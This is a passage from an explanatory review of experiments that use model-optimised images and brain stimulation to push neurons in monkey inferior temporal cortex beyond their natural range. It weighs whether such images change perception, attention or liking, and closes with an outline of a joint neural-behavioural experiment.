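The first site's average response to the altered images was 75 per cent above its strongest response to an original photograph, and the second site's was 13 per cent above. The third site's average was slightly below its strongest response to an original, although its gain was about as large as its natural range. Fifty photographs are a small set for estimating each site's maximum. The thousands shown on the first day would give a better estimate, even though the monkeys saw each only twice.

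In four further experiments, the targets were combinations of sites. The intended change averaged 2.7*σ*, about 2.6 times the side effect on single images. The ratio rose to 4.9 when the researchers first averaged the changes across images, because the side effects partly cancelled. These ratios somewhat overstate the precision, because the formula divides the side effect by √(*n* − 1). Responses moved reliably in the chosen direction, but with ten sites, a side effect of about 1.07*σ* on a single image corresponds to a total unintended change of 3 × 1.07, or 3.2*σ*, slightly more than the intended 2.7*σ*.

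In three of these four experiments, most of the directions were also ones the model had predicted would be easy. The model ranked the directions fairly well but overestimated how far the responses would move.

In a demonstration closer to natural viewing, the monkeys saw sequences of eight views cropped from each of 12 smartphone photographs. The group divided the MIT logo into 11 columns and used each column as a target pattern for six sites. The average changes in firing, plotted as a grid, formed a recognisable logo.

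Gaziv and colleagues say that the alterations drive IT to "rarely observed" states. If natural responses along a target direction followed a bell curve, about one natural image in 300 would lie 2.7*σ* or more above the average. A set of 50 photographs would probably contain no such image, but a set of 10,000 would contain roughly 30. The combined pattern across all the sites could be rarer, but 50 photographs are too few to show that it lies outside the natural range.

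The researchers describe the alterations as nearly imperceptible but did not test this on any observer. They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to similar perceptions. IT contains roughly 10 million neurons, so a large change at ten sites could leave the rest of the population's activity almost unchanged. They leave tests of perception and behaviour to future work.

### Experiments that come closer to joining the two

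In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tested the same images on neurons and on behaviour. They altered human faces to look like monkey faces, partly with an encoding model fitted to 22 face neurons. The largest alterations averaged about 11 per cent of the pixel range, somewhat more than in the 2023 experiment on people.

The most effective method aimed for the pattern of responses that monkey faces normally produce. People classified 64 per cent of its images as monkeys, but a program trained to distinguish the two kinds of face using the recorded neurons classified only 19 per cent that way. Even so, images that shifted the neurons further towards the target also tended to mislead more people. This correlation was as high as it could be, given how much people disagreed with one another. Images designed to fool a group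 of 14 ordinary networks barely affected either the neurons or people.

This again links neural activity in one species to perception in another, and the target was an ordinary response. Two other versions of the method maximised the response of a single modelled neuron and also misled many people, but Yuan and colleagues scored them by category rather than against that neuron's strongest natural response.

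Direct stimulation gives better evidence that extra activity in IT can change what an animal sees. Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, trained monkeys to report when light pulses activated neurons there. A program then searched for image distortions that the animals found hard to tell apart from the stimulation. Shahbazi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptography of face neurons*, repeated this with electrical stimulation. When they stimulated a face patch, faces appeared in the images that matched the stimulation, even if the monkey was looking at another kind of object. Stimulation outside the patch did not add faces to objects.

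*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that electrical stimulation planned with a model shifted one monkey's visual choices in the intended direction, though the effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.043). The model could not predict which sites would have the larger effects. An electrode activates many neighbouring cells at once, in combinations that perhaps no image can produce, so these results do not show that an optimised image would have the same effect.

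The evidence linking neural responses to attention is correlational. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* describes an experiment in which images were evolved to activate sites in two monkeys' brains, and the same animals then looked freely at 5,223 photographs. As measured with AlexNet, the evolved images were more similar to the places where the monkeys looked first (0.47 in one animal) than to places they had not looked at (0.42). Scrambled versions of the evolved images scored 0.44 for the viewed places, so part of the similarity came from general image properties. The study did not test whether the evolved images themselves attract the monkeys' gaze.

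The evidence that a stronger neural response affects liking is even weaker. Chen and colleagues did not report ratings or choices for their amygdala images, and Li and colleagues did not use brain activity in the task that raised people's happiness ratings.

### What a joint experiment would need

No published experiment seems to have shown that an image both drives a subject's neurons beyond their natural range and changes that subject's choice, liking or attention. Such an experiment could use monkeys with implanted electrodes, or patients who already have electrodes for medical reasons.

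Experimenters would first confirm, on fresh trials, that the optimised image evokes a stronger response than the most effective images from a large natural set. They would choose in advance a behavioural measure that has room to change, such as how quickly someone recognises a face or how much noise can be added before they fail to recognise it. To test liking or attention, they could show two images side by side, swap their positions at random, and record which one the subject looks at or chooses. Any reward would have to be the same for both choices, because otherwise an animal might simply learn which image brings the better reward.

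The most informative comparison would use a series of images that drive the neurons at, say, 50, 75, 100, 125 and 150 per cent of their natural maximum. If behaviour keeps changing above 100 per cent, the response beyond the natural maximum may matter. If behaviour levels off there, the extra spikes probably add nothing to it. The series would also need control images that are altered by the same amount but don't raise the response. Yuan and colleagues made such controls by turning the pattern of pixel changes upside down before adding it to the image.

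Even a clear change in perception or behaviour would leave open whether the recorded neurons caused it, because the image also affects millions of others. Experimenters could test this by temporarily reducing the recorded neurons' activity while showing the same image. If those neurons are responsible, the change should be smaller.
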